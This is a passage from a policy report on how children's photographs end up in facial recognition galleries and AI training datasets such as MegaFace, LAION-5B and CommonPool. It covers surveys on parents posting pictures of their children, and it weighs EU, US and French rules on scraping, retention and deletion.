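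The state and city describe an incident in the autumn of 2025 in which masked agents stopped two teenagers on bicycles near an Illinois high school. One said he was 16 and a US citizen but was not carrying his school identity card. An agent allegedly asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", and the colleague pointed a phone at the boy's face. The plaintiffs say agents have used the application more than 100,000 times since about June 2025, but they do not claim that all of those scans were of minors.

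They also dispute which rules apply. A departmental directive from September 2023 barred agents from acting on a face match alone and required a trained person to review possible matches. It included no special protection for children. The plaintiffs allege that the department withdrew it by 14 February 2025. Later that year, a federal oversight board found that the directive was no longer on the department's website, and officials could not confirm whether it was still in force.

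According to the lawsuit, the department keeps what Mobile Fortify collects for up to fifteen years, whatever the person's age or citizenship. If that is right, a picture of a sixteen-year-old taken in 2025 could remain searchable until he is 31. A phone picture taken in the street is harder to match than a passport portrait, and fifteen years is a long gap, but most facial growth is complete by sixteen.

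## Where children's photographs have been copied

Border agencies take the photographs they search, but Clearview and PimEyes copied theirs from the web. Researchers also copied faces and captioned pictures from the web to train software. Companies rarely let outsiders examine their collections, but several research groups published theirs. Auditors have since examined parts of the published collections, which gives a rough idea of how many childhood pictures are already available for future systems to use.

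### Family albums in a face recognition set

In June 2014 Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, released 100 million photographs and videos that users had uploaded under licences permitting reuse. It did not notify the users. As a safeguard it distributed links instead of files, so that a picture would drop out of the collection if its owner deleted or hid it. In 2015 a team at the University of Washington downloaded pictures from the collection and made MegaFace, a set of more than four million photographs of about 672,000 people, for training and testing face recognition. The team distributed the files, so deleting a picture from Flickr did not remove it from MegaFace.

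Flickr was attractive as a source partly because it had many photographs of young people, on whom face recognition performed badly. *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, a 2019 New York Times investigation, reported that more than 100 organisations entered the university's MegaFace contest, including Google, Tencent and the Russian company NtechLab. The university counted over 300 research groups that had worked with the dataset.

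The reporters asked for a copy of MegaFace and got access within a minute. The dataset contains no names, but each picture carries the number of the Flickr account it came from. The University of Washington had sorted the faces into folders by account and offered a separate file with the full web address of every image. The reporters used the account numbers to trace the photographers. A mother in Illinois had opened her account in 2005 and mostly forgotten it, and the set included one of her children, by now a nineteen-year-old student. It also included a fifteen-year-old in Las Vegas, pictured as a toddler, because an uncle had posted an album after a family reunion.

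None of this required face recognition. Tracing accounts can establish that particular children are in MegaFace and that a stranger could identify them, but it can't give a total, and a count is hard to find. The reporters did estimate how many people in the set came from Illinois. They got 6,000 from locations that users had typed in and as many as 13,000 from coordinates stored in the photographs.

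MegaFace holds about seven pictures per person on average, so if a family used Flickr for years, the dataset may include pictures of the same child at several ages.

The university stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, saying the contest was over. NtechLab says it deleted its copy, but outsiders can't check what the other recipients did. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) merged MegaFace with three other face sets into a pool of about 69.55 million images to test software that disguises faces to protect privacy. They kept only about 100,000 of the images. WebFace42M, one of the other three sets, has also gone from its official site, but *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) analyses a copy downloaded in December 2024.

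### Children in the captioned sets

Developers train image generators on captioned pictures, and they need far more pictures than any face dataset holds. LAION-5B, from the German nonprofit LAION, is a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with its accompanying text. The developers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney trained their models on parts of it.

In June 2024 the campaign group Human Rights Watch reported that it had found 170 photographs of Brazilian children through the list. A month later, the group's *Australia* added 190 photographs of Australian children. The researchers checked whether the caption, web address or file data identified a child. One picture showed a two-year-old girl touching her newborn sister's fingers, and the text and file data revealed both names and the hospital. Another showed two boys at a mural, with their full names, their ages (three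 and four) and the name of their preschool in Perth. One image came from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" so that it would not appear in searches.

The group's work proves that identifiable children are on the list but gives no basis for estimating how many. The group says it reviewed less than 0.0001% of the entries, and Xataka On's *AI Models Are Being Trained With Photos of Children* quotes the group's researcher describing a random set of about 5,000 images. But if 190 of every 5,000 entries showed Australian children, LAION-5B would hold about 220 million such pictures, or nearly forty for every child in Australia. The researchers almost certainly found the pictures through a more directed search, perhaps of captions.

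Two random samples provide a better basis for estimating how often children appear. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, labelled 2,000 images from LAION-Face, which contains the 50 million pictures with a detected face from an earlier LAION list of 400 million. Of the images they could agree on, 11.9% showed somebody who looked under 18. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, labelled 10,000 images showing people from Google's CC3M, a smaller and more selective set. About 42% of CC3M's images showed people, and 16.9% of the sample included a child.

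About 1.5% of the entries in the earlier LAION list show a child's face, and about 7% of CC3M's images show a child. In LAION's later list of 5.85 billion entries, those shares would be roughly 90 million and 400 million pictures. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because LAION drew both lists from the same kind of source and a face search needs a visible face. Both counts include some drawings and statues, and neither shows how many pictures come with a name. Even at the lower share, 5,000 entries picked at random would contain about 75 pictures of children, from anywhere in the world.

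LAION took the list offline in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. According to Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse*, the new version no longer includes the photographs the group had reported, which showed 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. LAION had replied earlier that children and their guardians were responsible for taking pictures off the web, which it called the most effective protection.

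Builders of later datasets can adopt the corrections made to LAION, but nothing forces people who hold old copies to do so. *MONET* (2026), a collection of captioned pictures, kept only the LAION links that remain in the cleaned version. This filter excluded 1.29 million images.

Removing every image of a child automatically is harder. Kireev and colleagues detected at most 75.3% of the children in their CC3M sample by combining a commercial age estimator with a language model that read the captions. Creţu and colleagues later reached 93.9% on the same sample, but their detector also flagged 35% of the images without children. On LAION-Face, it found 87.3% of the children, which would leave about 519,000 images of children among the 34.3 million that could still be downloaded. *Neglected Risks* (Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) proposed a similar filter to protect privacy. One version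 deliberately keeps pictures in which a child's face is not visible, because they pose little risk of tracking.

### What the CommonPool audit adds

The largest recent audit, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), covers DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned pictures that researchers released in 2023 as a successor to LAION-5B. Its download program blurs faces by default. In April 2025, Hong, Hutson and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the list and searched it for personal information. They found children's passports and birth certificates, and a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed whose caption gave the child's full name and condition.

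To test the blurring, the team ran a second, commercial face detector over 100,000 random images. It reported faces in 1,445 images where the built-in detector had found none, and people who checked those images confirmed real human faces in 854. Scaled up to the full list, that means the program leaves faces visible in 100 to 119 million pictures. In 48 of the 854, a face clearly belonged to a child under 13, which corresponds to about six million pictures in the full list, or 4.5 to 8 million allowing for chance.

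Those six million are a poor gallery for facial recognition. In most of the 854 images, the face covered fewer than 400 pixels, about 20 by 20, while a network like MagFace takes images of 112 by 112. The faces that the program does blur are the greater concern, because users can switch the blurring off. The list also gives the position of every detected face so that the program can blur it, and anybody can use those positions to cut the faces out.

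The files may also show where a picture was taken. In the random 0.1%, about 102,000 images had a location tag. The team re-examined 5,000 of these and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. If these rates hold throughout, the full list links to roughly 29 million pictures with an exact location. About 6% of the pictures with precise coordinates also had a full name in the file, usually in the field for the camera's owner or the artist. In a family snapshot, the person named may well be a parent.

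Hong and colleagues also looked for children in pictures from websites that take part in American child-privacy programmes. The sample contained 315 such pictures, and only 14 showed a child's face. Most pictures of children evidently come from elsewhere, such as family blogs, newspapers and image hosts, so a rule aimed only at children's websites would miss nearly all of them.

In the two years to April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample stopped working. In about a fifth of the failures, the site refused access. Deleting a picture or blocking the program that downloads it protects the picture from people who download CommonPool later, but people had already downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times.

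Children also appear in datasets that were not built to collect pictures of people. *Large image datasets* (2020) lists 30 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection for teaching software to recognize objects, that contain pictures of infants and children, including "crib", "bib" and "seat belt". Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, searched the LAION list of 400 million images for pregnancy ultrasounds and detected thousands of names, locations and other private details. An ultrasound can't be used to match an adult's face, but it can link a family name to a place and a due date.

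### Which copies could link a child to an adult

The risk depends on what the holder of a copy has and what work remains.

| Copy | What the holder has | What a search for an adult would still require |
|---|---|---|
| Searchable gallery, such as Clearview's | Templates and source pages | Only the adult's picture |
| Face recognition training set, such as MegaFace | Cropped faces, grouped by person | Templates, and a link from the account to a name |
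| Image generator's training set, such as LAION-5B | Links and captions, some with names | Downloading the pictures, finding the faces and computing templates |
| Trained face recognition network | Parameters only | A separate gallery |
| Trained image generator | Parameters only | It has no search function |

Turning a training set into a gallery takes little work. Creţu and colleagues ran a large image-reading model over all 34.3 million LAION-Face pictures in nine days on eight graphics processors, and computing face templates takes much less computation. Wei and colleagues have already used ArcFace to find people who appeared in more than one of their four face sets. *Contamination at the Operating Point* also searches for people who are in both a training set and a test set, but it reports only overall rates because the comparison could identify individuals without their consent.

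The toddler pictures of the boy in Las Vegas are probably safe for now from a direct match with a photograph of him as an adult. Networks missed most toddler-to-adult pairs even at a false accept rate of about 1%, at which a search of MegaFace's 672,000 people would return some 6,700 strangers. A picture from age fourteen would be much easier to match, as NIST's border test showed with a larger gallery. Flickr snapshots are lower in quality than border photographs, so the match rate would be lower than in that test, but a searcher who knew the family's home town could use the location data to rule out most of the strangers.

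Image generators cause a different kind of harm. Human Rights Watch's main concern is that people use them to make sexual images of real children from a few innocent photographs, and this can happen even to children whose pictures were never in any training set. The group also warns that generators can reproduce training pictures exactly. LAION disputes this for models trained on its list, but Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen produced nearly identical copies of training images when given captions from their training data. Someone could recover a child's picture this way only if they already had its caption, so having just the face of an unknown adult would not be enough.

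### What general-purpose models know about private people

Models that handle both pictures and text can learn from faces and names together. In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. They queried it with several photographs of one person and could tell with very high accuracy whether that person had been in its training data, because the model had learned to associate faces with names. They propose this as a way to prove that a developer used someone's pictures without permission. The result does not show that a model would remember a child from one captioned school picture, or recognize that child fifteen years later.

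Comparing two photographs that a user supplies is a separate skill, and chatbots have been poor at it. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* found that open models performed much worse than specialised networks. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), four general-purpose models had equal error rates of 16% to 34% on a standard test, where guessing would give 50%. The chatbots tested were fairly small open models, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

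A chatbot that can run other programs could identify someone without being good at faces itself, by passing the picture to a specialised network or a face search site and reading the pages that come back. Models are already fairly good at the second step. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MultiPriv*, asked models to link scattered pictures and documents to one invented person. They report that 60% of widely used models could do this kind of reasoning, with up to 80% accuracy. Because the people were invented, the test measures how well a model assembles evidence, not what it remembers about real people. There is very little public evidence on whether a current model can name a private adult from a face alone.

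### What parents and young adults report

Audits of web collections miss everything that parents post behind a login. The platforms hold those pictures too, often dated and grouped by family, and surveys give some idea of how many there are. The University of Southampton's *Harmful Sharenting in the UK* reports a nationally representative 2025 survey of 1,013 British parents, which found that 45% shared their children's pictures and details on social media ("sharenting"), mostly on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. That matches a 2017 survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, so eight years of warnings seem to have changed little.

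Of the parents who posted, 82.7% said their account was private. If that is accurate, only about 8% of British parents were posting their children's pictures on open accounts, where a company like Clearview could easily copy them. This is probably the most reassuring number in either survey, but an account that is private today may have been public when a search company copied its pictures. Friends can also reshare what they see, and schools, clubs and newspapers publish children's pictures too.

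One parent in six reported that their child had suffered at least one harm from a list that included cyberbullying, contact from strangers, identity theft and breaches of privacy. The University of Southampton's *Researchers campaign to raise awareness of ‘sharenting’ dangers* (2025) presents this as proof of a direct link between posting and crimes against children, and the BBC's *Children at risk of identity theft and fraud from 'sharenting'* reports an increased risk.

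The survey does not support so strong a conclusion. Children are bullied and approached by strangers whether or not their parents post, so the rate of reported harm among parents who posted needs to be compared with the rate among the 55% who did not, which neither publication gives. According to the brief, reports of harm were more common among parents who posted often and took weak precautions. But those parents may also have children who spend more time online, or may be more likely to notice trouble.

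The brief also reports no statistically significant difference in harm between private and public accounts, and concludes that privacy settings give false security. But a survey of this size could easily miss a real benefit from private accounts. About 456 parents posted, and only about 80 of them (17%) did so publicly. If one in six of the private group reported harm, the public group's rate would have had to reach about 26% for the difference to be significant.

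Ghafourian, Micallef and Patil asked people about childhood photographs of themselves in *From the Childhood Past*, a study presented at a USENIX conference in 2024. In early 2022 they surveyed Americans aged 18 to 30, mostly through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They discarded more than half of the responses, largely because people failed attention checks, and kept 382.

Of those, 264 (69%) said a parent had posted about them during childhood. Among these 264, 22% had appeared online as infants or toddlers and 67% as teenagers. Nearly half of the whole sample therefore has pictures or other posts online from the teenage years, the riskiest for face matching. Younger people will have a larger share from early childhood. Most of this group were past infancy before Facebook opened to the public in 2006, whereas Ghafourian and colleagues cite an estimate that the average child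 now has 1,500 pictures online by age five.

The young adults were fairly tolerant of parents posting children's pictures. They rated how acceptable different audiences for the pictures were on a scale from 1 to 7, giving close friends 5.05, the general public 3.36 and employers 3.28. Four in five of those whose parents had posted about them found it acceptable to share pictures to keep in touch with family and friends, compared with 56% of the rest. Growing up with the practice may make people accept it, or relaxed families may produce both the posts and the attitude. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. The questionnaire covered only audiences of people looking at pictures. Of these, the general public is closest to a gallery that anyone can search, and the young adults rated it among the least acceptable.

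Neither survey measured face matching, and self-reports would be a bad way to do it because parents and children can't report searches they never hear about. Identity theft can also stay hidden until a young adult first applies for credit. The Southampton parents all had children under 18, so it was too early for most of the harms that concern adults. A direct test would need adult volunteers who let researchers search a large gallery containing their childhood pictures and count how many the software finds.

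## Rules on collecting and keeping children's photographs, and the case for stricter ones

A childhood photograph goes through several stages before anyone can use it to identify or expose an adult. A parent, school or newspaper posts it, a platform stores it, and other companies may copy it, compute a template from it or train a network on it. Each of the main laws covers only some of these stages.

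### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018, and the United Kingdom kept a nearly identical version when it left. Both versions cover any information about an identifiable person, including an ordinary photograph. Article 5 requires organisations to collect only the personal data necessary for their stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary for that purpose (storage limitation), but it sets no fixed period. A school that takes portraits for identity cards has a reason to keep them while the pupils attend, but would need another reason to keep them until the pupils are thirty.

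Article 9 sets stricter rules for templates, the biometric data extracted from a face to identify a person. An organisation may process them only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. An album of school portraits therefore becomes much harder to hold lawfully once its owner computes templates to recognise the pupils.

The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so it hardly affects a parent who sends pictures to relatives. It does apply to the platform that stores them. In 2003, under an earlier law with the same exemption, the EU's highest court ruled that publishing information about people on an open web page is not a household activity. A parent with a public account may therefore have duties under the GDPR too.

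Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased. The grounds listed in the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* include unlawful processing, an objection not outweighed by a stronger interest, and an online service having collected the data from a child. The last ground still applies after the child has grown up. *How does the right to erasure apply to children*, from Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, quotes the law's preamble, which gives the right to people who consented as children without fully understanding the risks.

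That ground fits an account that the child opened. It fits less well when a mother posted the picture from her own account. In that case, the grown child would probably have to object to the processing instead. *A Child's Right to be Forgotten* points out that the right does not apply where processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A local newspaper, for example, may well be entitled to keep a fifteen-year-old's sports result online.

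Regulators have used the GDPR against face search companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists fines against Clearview AI of €20 million each in Italy and France in 2022, and €30 million in the Netherlands in 2024. The Italian regulator also found that Clearview had breached the storage limit, banned further collection and ordered the company to erase its data on people in Italy. Vlačihová nevertheless considers the case a poor result so far for European enforcement. Clearview is an American company that sells mainly to American agencies, so European regulators probably have little to seize.

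The UK's ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 for scraping pictures of UK residents, but Clearview won its first appeal. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that UK law does apply to the company, finding that its processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour and that selling to foreign police does not exempt it (ICO, 2025, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*). Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

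Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. One likely reason is that a face does not show which country a person lives in, so the company cannot easily remove one country's residents without removing many other people or investigating each picture.

### The European ban on scraping faces

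The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule. Since February 2025 it has banned using AI to build or enlarge face recognition databases by copying pictures of faces in bulk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban applies only if four conditions are all met: somebody sells, puts into service or uses the system; its aim is to build or enlarge a face recognition database; it gathers pictures without targeting particular people; and the pictures come from the internet or security cameras.

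The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban. In the Forum's summary, a collection counts if someone can use it for face recognition, even if it also has other uses, and posting a picture on social media is not consent. But the ban does not cover scraping tools that use no AI, the collection of pictures of specific people for law enforcement, or systems that gather faces to train generators of fictitious people. A company could therefore still collect children's faces to train such a generator, subject to the GDPR and copyright law. The status of a face recognition training set such as MegaFace is less clear, because its owner could turn it into a searchable gallery with little work.

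The ban also does not seem to stop police from using databases built before it took effect, which the Forum calls a possible legal gap. The ban therefore mainly protects pictures that parents post from now on, and only if authorities enforce it. PimEyes was still operating in autumn 2026.

### American rules for children and for biometrics

In the United States, the main national rule on children's data comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The rule requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13, if the services are aimed at these children or know they are collecting data from them. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) strengthened these requirements, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

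The rule now counts biometric identifiers, including facial templates, as personal information. Companies asked the FTC to cover only identifiers that a business actually uses to recognize people. The FTC kept the wider wording, "can be used", partly because the narrower one might encourage businesses to collect and store sensitive data for future use. It also refused to exempt biometric data that companies promptly delete.

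Companies may keep a child's data only as long as the specific purposes for collecting it reasonably require. They must publish a policy that states those purposes, the business need for keeping the data and a time frame for deleting it. The FTC rejected requests to let companies keep children's data indefinitely, for example to preserve game scores and purchases. However, each company chooses its own retention period, and improving the service can be one of its stated purposes. The FTC also rejected a proposal to require that retention be "proportionate" as well as necessary.

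A service now needs separate consent from the parent before giving a child's data to another company to train AI. It can ask during sign-up, as long as the parent takes a distinct action to agree. The requirement applies to disclosure to third parties, so a service that trains its own model on pictures it already holds seems to need only the general consent, with the use described in its notice.

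The rule has two large gaps for childhood photographs. It covers only data collected online from a child, so it does not cover a picture that a parent uploads from their own account. It also stops applying at 13, just as photographs become much easier to match with the adult, as the Australian passport archive showed.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to obtain a written release before it collects a fingerprint or a scan of someone's face geometry. The company must destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The law's definition of biometric data excludes photographs, so the law does not limit how long a company keeps photographs it never scans. State and local agencies are exempt.

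Individuals can sue under the Illinois law, which is rare for a privacy statute. According to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), a federal appeals court ruled in April 2026 that a limit of one recovery per person also applies to cases that were already pending when the state adopted it. Under that limit, if a company negligently scanned a child's face in 300 pictures, the child could claim $1,000 instead of as much as $300,000.

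An earlier settlement of an Illinois lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) barred Clearview from giving private customers access to its database except in compliance with the state's law, and required it to let Illinois residents opt out. A second settlement, for everyone in the United States whose face is or was in the database, would have paid the class the value of a 23% stake in the company but would have placed no further limits on what Clearview does.

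In July 2026, the Seventh Circuit threw out the approval of that second settlement in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) because nobody had represented people outside the four states whose residents would receive more. The judges did not object to the settlement's lack of limits on Clearview's business. They considered the nationwide claim speculative because the company had copied only publicly available pictures. An adult from most other states therefore has no clear legal way to get their school picture removed from the database.

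### What France asks of parents

France's *Loi no 2024-120 du 19 février 2024* (Journal officiel, 2024) covers the first stage, posting. It makes parents jointly responsible for protecting their child's right to their own image. They must involve the child in decisions according to the child's age and maturity. If the parents disagree, a judge can forbid one of them to publish anything about the child without the other's permission. If posts seriously harm the child's dignity, a court can transfer control of the child's image to someone else.

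The law neither bans posting nor fines parents who ignore it. If both parents agree, it lets them publish their toddler's pictures to the world unless this causes serious harm. In the title of a 2024 article in the legal journal Les Petites Affiches, Blandine Mallevaey asked whether the law is incoherent, useless and incomplete.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the French regulator can start urgent proceedings if an organisation ignores or fails to carry out a request to delete a minor's data. This may be the law's most practical provision, but it refers to minors, so someone who discovers the pictures at twenty-five may have to use the ordinary, slower route.

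| Law | Stage it mainly covers | Important gap for childhood photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Collection, storage, templates and training | Companies abroad that do not comply |
| EU AI Act | Untargeted scraping for face databases | Databases that already exist |
| US children's rule | Collection from under-13s, retention, sharing | Pictures posted by parents, and teenagers |
| Illinois law | Templates held by private companies | Photographs without templates, and government use |
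| French law of 2024 | Posting by parents | Parents who agree with each other |

### What deletion reaches

Deleting a photograph and deleting the template computed from it have different effects, because the company can still use whatever it keeps.

| What the company deletes | What it can still do |
|---|---|
| Template only | Compute a new one from the photograph, with better software if it likes |
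| Photograph only | Search with the old network, and perhaps reconstruct a rough face |
| Photograph and template | Use any network that it trained on the photograph |
| Photograph, template and network | Nothing with that picture, though others may hold copies |

Copies held by others are the hardest to erase. Some recipients of the MegaFace dataset, for example, may still have theirs. Under the GDPR, an organisation that must erase data it made public also has to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased. A platform can notify a business partner to which it sent the picture, but it often does not know who scraped its pages.

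Opting out of a face search service may not remove a person's childhood pictures from the results. The person usually uploads a current portrait, and the company blocks the stored pictures that match it, but the software may not match that portrait to the childhood pictures. At a strict threshold, the best network on the Large Age-Gap collection missed about seven in ten child-to-adult pairs, and an opt-out would miss childhood pictures at a similar rate. Those pictures would stay in the gallery, where better software might find them later. People who opt out should therefore submit some childhood photographs too, if they trust the company with them. The company could also refuse any search with a face that resembles the person's, but then it would have to keep the person's template indefinitely.

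Deleting a photograph from a training set does not change a network already trained on it, because training adjusted millions of parameters in response to all the pictures together. The developer can retrain the network without the picture, which is expensive, or try to adjust the parameters so that the network behaves as if it had never trained on it. Researchers call the second approach machine unlearning, and it is hard to prove that it has worked. The law firm Skadden (2021) raised the question for regulators of whether a company that must delete improperly used data may keep the models it developed with that data.

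In 2021 the FTC reached a settlement with Everalbum, maker of the photo storage app Ever, which had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. According to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*, the company had to delete the templates of users who had not expressly agreed. It also had to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information. Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021) describe this as apparently the first FTC settlement to require a company to delete technology as well as data.

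Earlier settlements had let companies keep what they built. According to the JOLT Digest, FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum order an "important course correction" and contrasted it with a $170 million Google case over children's data. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement* treats the model as the gain from the wrongdoing. On that view, a company might treat a fine alone as a business expense, because it would still own the product.

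Companies can take years to delete photographs that were shared improperly. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid broke its own privacy policy by giving about three million user photographs to Clarifai, a face recognition company. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its parent company in March 2026. HaystackID's *FTC's OkCupid Action Reframes AI Training Data as a Consumer Protection Issue* reports that the settlement included a 20-year order but no fine. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, then deleted the photographs and the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

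Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the OkCupid users' photographs, and it told a member of Congress about the models, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). It had held the pictures for twelve years, long enough for a six-year-old to become an adult. The users were adults, so the case is not evidence about children's pictures, but the same could easily happen to a school photographer's archive.

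Deleting a network does little for any individual child's privacy, because other companies' networks would recognize the child just as well. But it keeps a company from profiting from pictures it had no right to use, which makes taking them less tempting. The deterrent effect on other companies is hard to measure, and model deletion orders are still too rare for anyone to know whether there is one.

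### Reasons for stricter limits

The FTC's reason for covering biometric identifiers was that people can't change them as they can a leaked password, so they could identify a child "for the rest of their life". That is less true of a young child's face than of a fingerprint. In the Australian archive, even the best program failed to recognise most babies and two-year-olds after ten years, so growth gives small children some of the protection that changing a password would. By fourteen, however, the FTC's claim is close to true of faces for at least ten years, so its argument is strongest for the teenagers whom the American rule leaves out.

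Supporters of stricter limits also argue that the child did not choose to be online. This moral argument holds whether or not software can match the pictures. Parents post many of the images themselves without always realising the consequences, according to the French Senate's *Garantir le respect du droit à l'image des enfants* (2023), which cites a study finding that 53% of French parents had shared content about their children. Laws that rely on parental consent leave the decision to the people posting the images.

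Most young adults in the American survey by Ghafourian and colleagues were fairly relaxed about their parents posting pictures of them. This weakens the case for stopping parents, but not the case for letting children decide later. The survey also did not ask about software that could link the pictures to their adult faces. A right to erase the pictures at eighteen would require nothing of the relaxed majority and give the others a choice they never had.

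A third argument for stricter rules is that stored photographs can reveal more as software improves. The evidence for this is good. NIST's tests show large falls in miss rates, and the owner of an old photograph can run it through each new program. Tools for researching a person after a match are improving too. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on the person's online identity, background and associates. With such a tool, a match to one school picture could lead to far more information than the page where the picture appeared.

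The argument is less certain for very young children, whose photographs may lack the information any future program would need. This is probably not a serious obstacle for photographs of ten-year-olds, since the best program tested on the Australian archive already matched most pairs of passport pictures taken at ages ten and twenty.

### Objections, and how they hold up

Strict limits would do the most serious harm to missing and exploited children. Police in China have used facial recognition to reunite people with their families after decades, and American agencies want similar tools. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which polices many Native American communities, sought six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations. The request does not show how many people the agency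 found.

The Chinese successes in finding missing children depended mostly on photographs that people had collected for that purpose, for example on a charity's website, or that the state already held, for example in police records. No published account of these cases mentions a collection scraped from strangers' family albums. A law could let families and charities keep a missing child's picture for as long as the search lasts and forbid companies to store everyone else's.

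Strict limits are harder to reconcile with finding a child who is being abused now. An investigator who has only a picture of an unknown child may need to search the open web, where a school or relative may have posted a photo of the same child a few months earlier. A complete ban on scraped galleries could prevent that search. But the search works best on recent pictures, as the Clarkson cohort showed, so a law that allowed scraped galleries for this purpose alone could require their owners to delete pictures after two or three years without losing much of the benefit.

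Any such exception would need tight control. The Delhi police acquired face recognition to trace missing children and later used it on protesters.

Families also have good reasons to share pictures. Grandparents live far away, parents want advice and support, and clubs want to celebrate their teams. These are strong arguments against a ban on posting, but none of the laws described here contains one. The case against limiting what companies do with the pictures is much weaker, because a grandmother can still enjoy a photograph that has no caption, that only relatives can open and that no search company has copied.

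Mandatory deletion would need more care, because many people would be upset if a platform erased their family album after a set time. Relatives may also disagree, as when a brother wants to keep the birthday picture that his sister wants to remove. It would be better to apply the time limit to templates, scraped copies and pictures that a service holds for its own purposes, and to leave the family's album alone until someone in it asks for a change.

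The last objection is that a childhood picture adds nothing because most adults have recent pictures online under their own names. This is largely right for naming an unknown adult, since a recent picture will match far more easily. The extra risk falls on adults who have no recent named pictures online. Some of them have avoided publicity for a serious reason, such as a violent former partner, and a captioned childhood photograph in an old newspaper could be the only place a stranger could learn their name.

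The objection does not address the worry about exposing a childhood. Somebody who knows an adult's name can use it to find what the adult's parents posted, such as a hospital stay, the family's religion, an embarrassing video or a former name. A recent named photograph makes this easier, because a searcher who has only a face can use it to find the name, and then the captions and relatives' accounts. An uncaptioned picture in a stranger's album is safer, since only a face match is likely to find it.

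### Which measures depend on better matching

Whether a measure is justified today depends partly on whether it relies on software being able to recognize adults from their childhood photographs. Most of the common proposals do not rely on this.

| Measure | Reason that holds now | What better child-to-adult matching would add |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names, schools and places | Anyone can search captions as text | Fewer matches that lead straight to a name |
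| Banning scraped face databases | Programs can already match many teenagers' pictures, and copies are hard to recall | The same risk for younger children |
| Short retention of templates and company-held pictures | Stored data can leak, and teenagers' pictures already match | The main reason for limits on pictures of preschool children |
| Separate consent for training | Parents and children should decide whether a company may use their pictures | Almost nothing |

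Removing names is the easiest measure and probably the most useful. In the example of a search among 1,000 people, a match was more likely to be wrong than right, but a matching first name in the caption made it almost certain. Without captions, the searcher can't make that check, and someone who starts with an unknown face finds a picture without a name. A parent's account name can still reveal the child's surname, and a visible school badge or an exact location stored in the image file can do as much harm as a caption.

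There is already a case for banning scraping, because current software can find most people from border photographs taken in their early teens, and deleting a picture does not delete the scraped copy. If fears of future matching proved exaggerated, a ban would have meant some lost business for search companies and some lost leads for investigators. Without a ban, nobody could undo the copying if those fears proved justified.

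Separate consent for training has a different purpose, which is to give families a say in who profits from their pictures. Refusing consent gives a child little protection, because a network trained on other children will also work on that child. Stopping networks from getting better at recognizing children would require limiting the training itself, which would also make them worse at finding missing children.

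The case for limiting how long photographs are kept depends more on the child's age than the case for any other measure. Facial recognition is already accurate enough on photographs taken at thirteen or later to justify short limits. For photographs taken between about six and twelve, results on good portraits also support short limits, but results on snapshots are weaker. For babies and toddlers, the case rests mainly on leaks and other misuse, and on the chance that matching will improve. A single short limit on templates and scraped copies at every age would still be reasonable, since a company rarely has a good reason to keep a baby's template for fifteen years.

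Stricter rules, such as forbidding parents to post uncaptioned baby pictures publicly or requiring platforms to remove every picture of a preschool child from old albums, would need better evidence. Today's software would rarely connect those pictures with an adult unless an account or a later photograph already did so, and the rules would burden families immediately.
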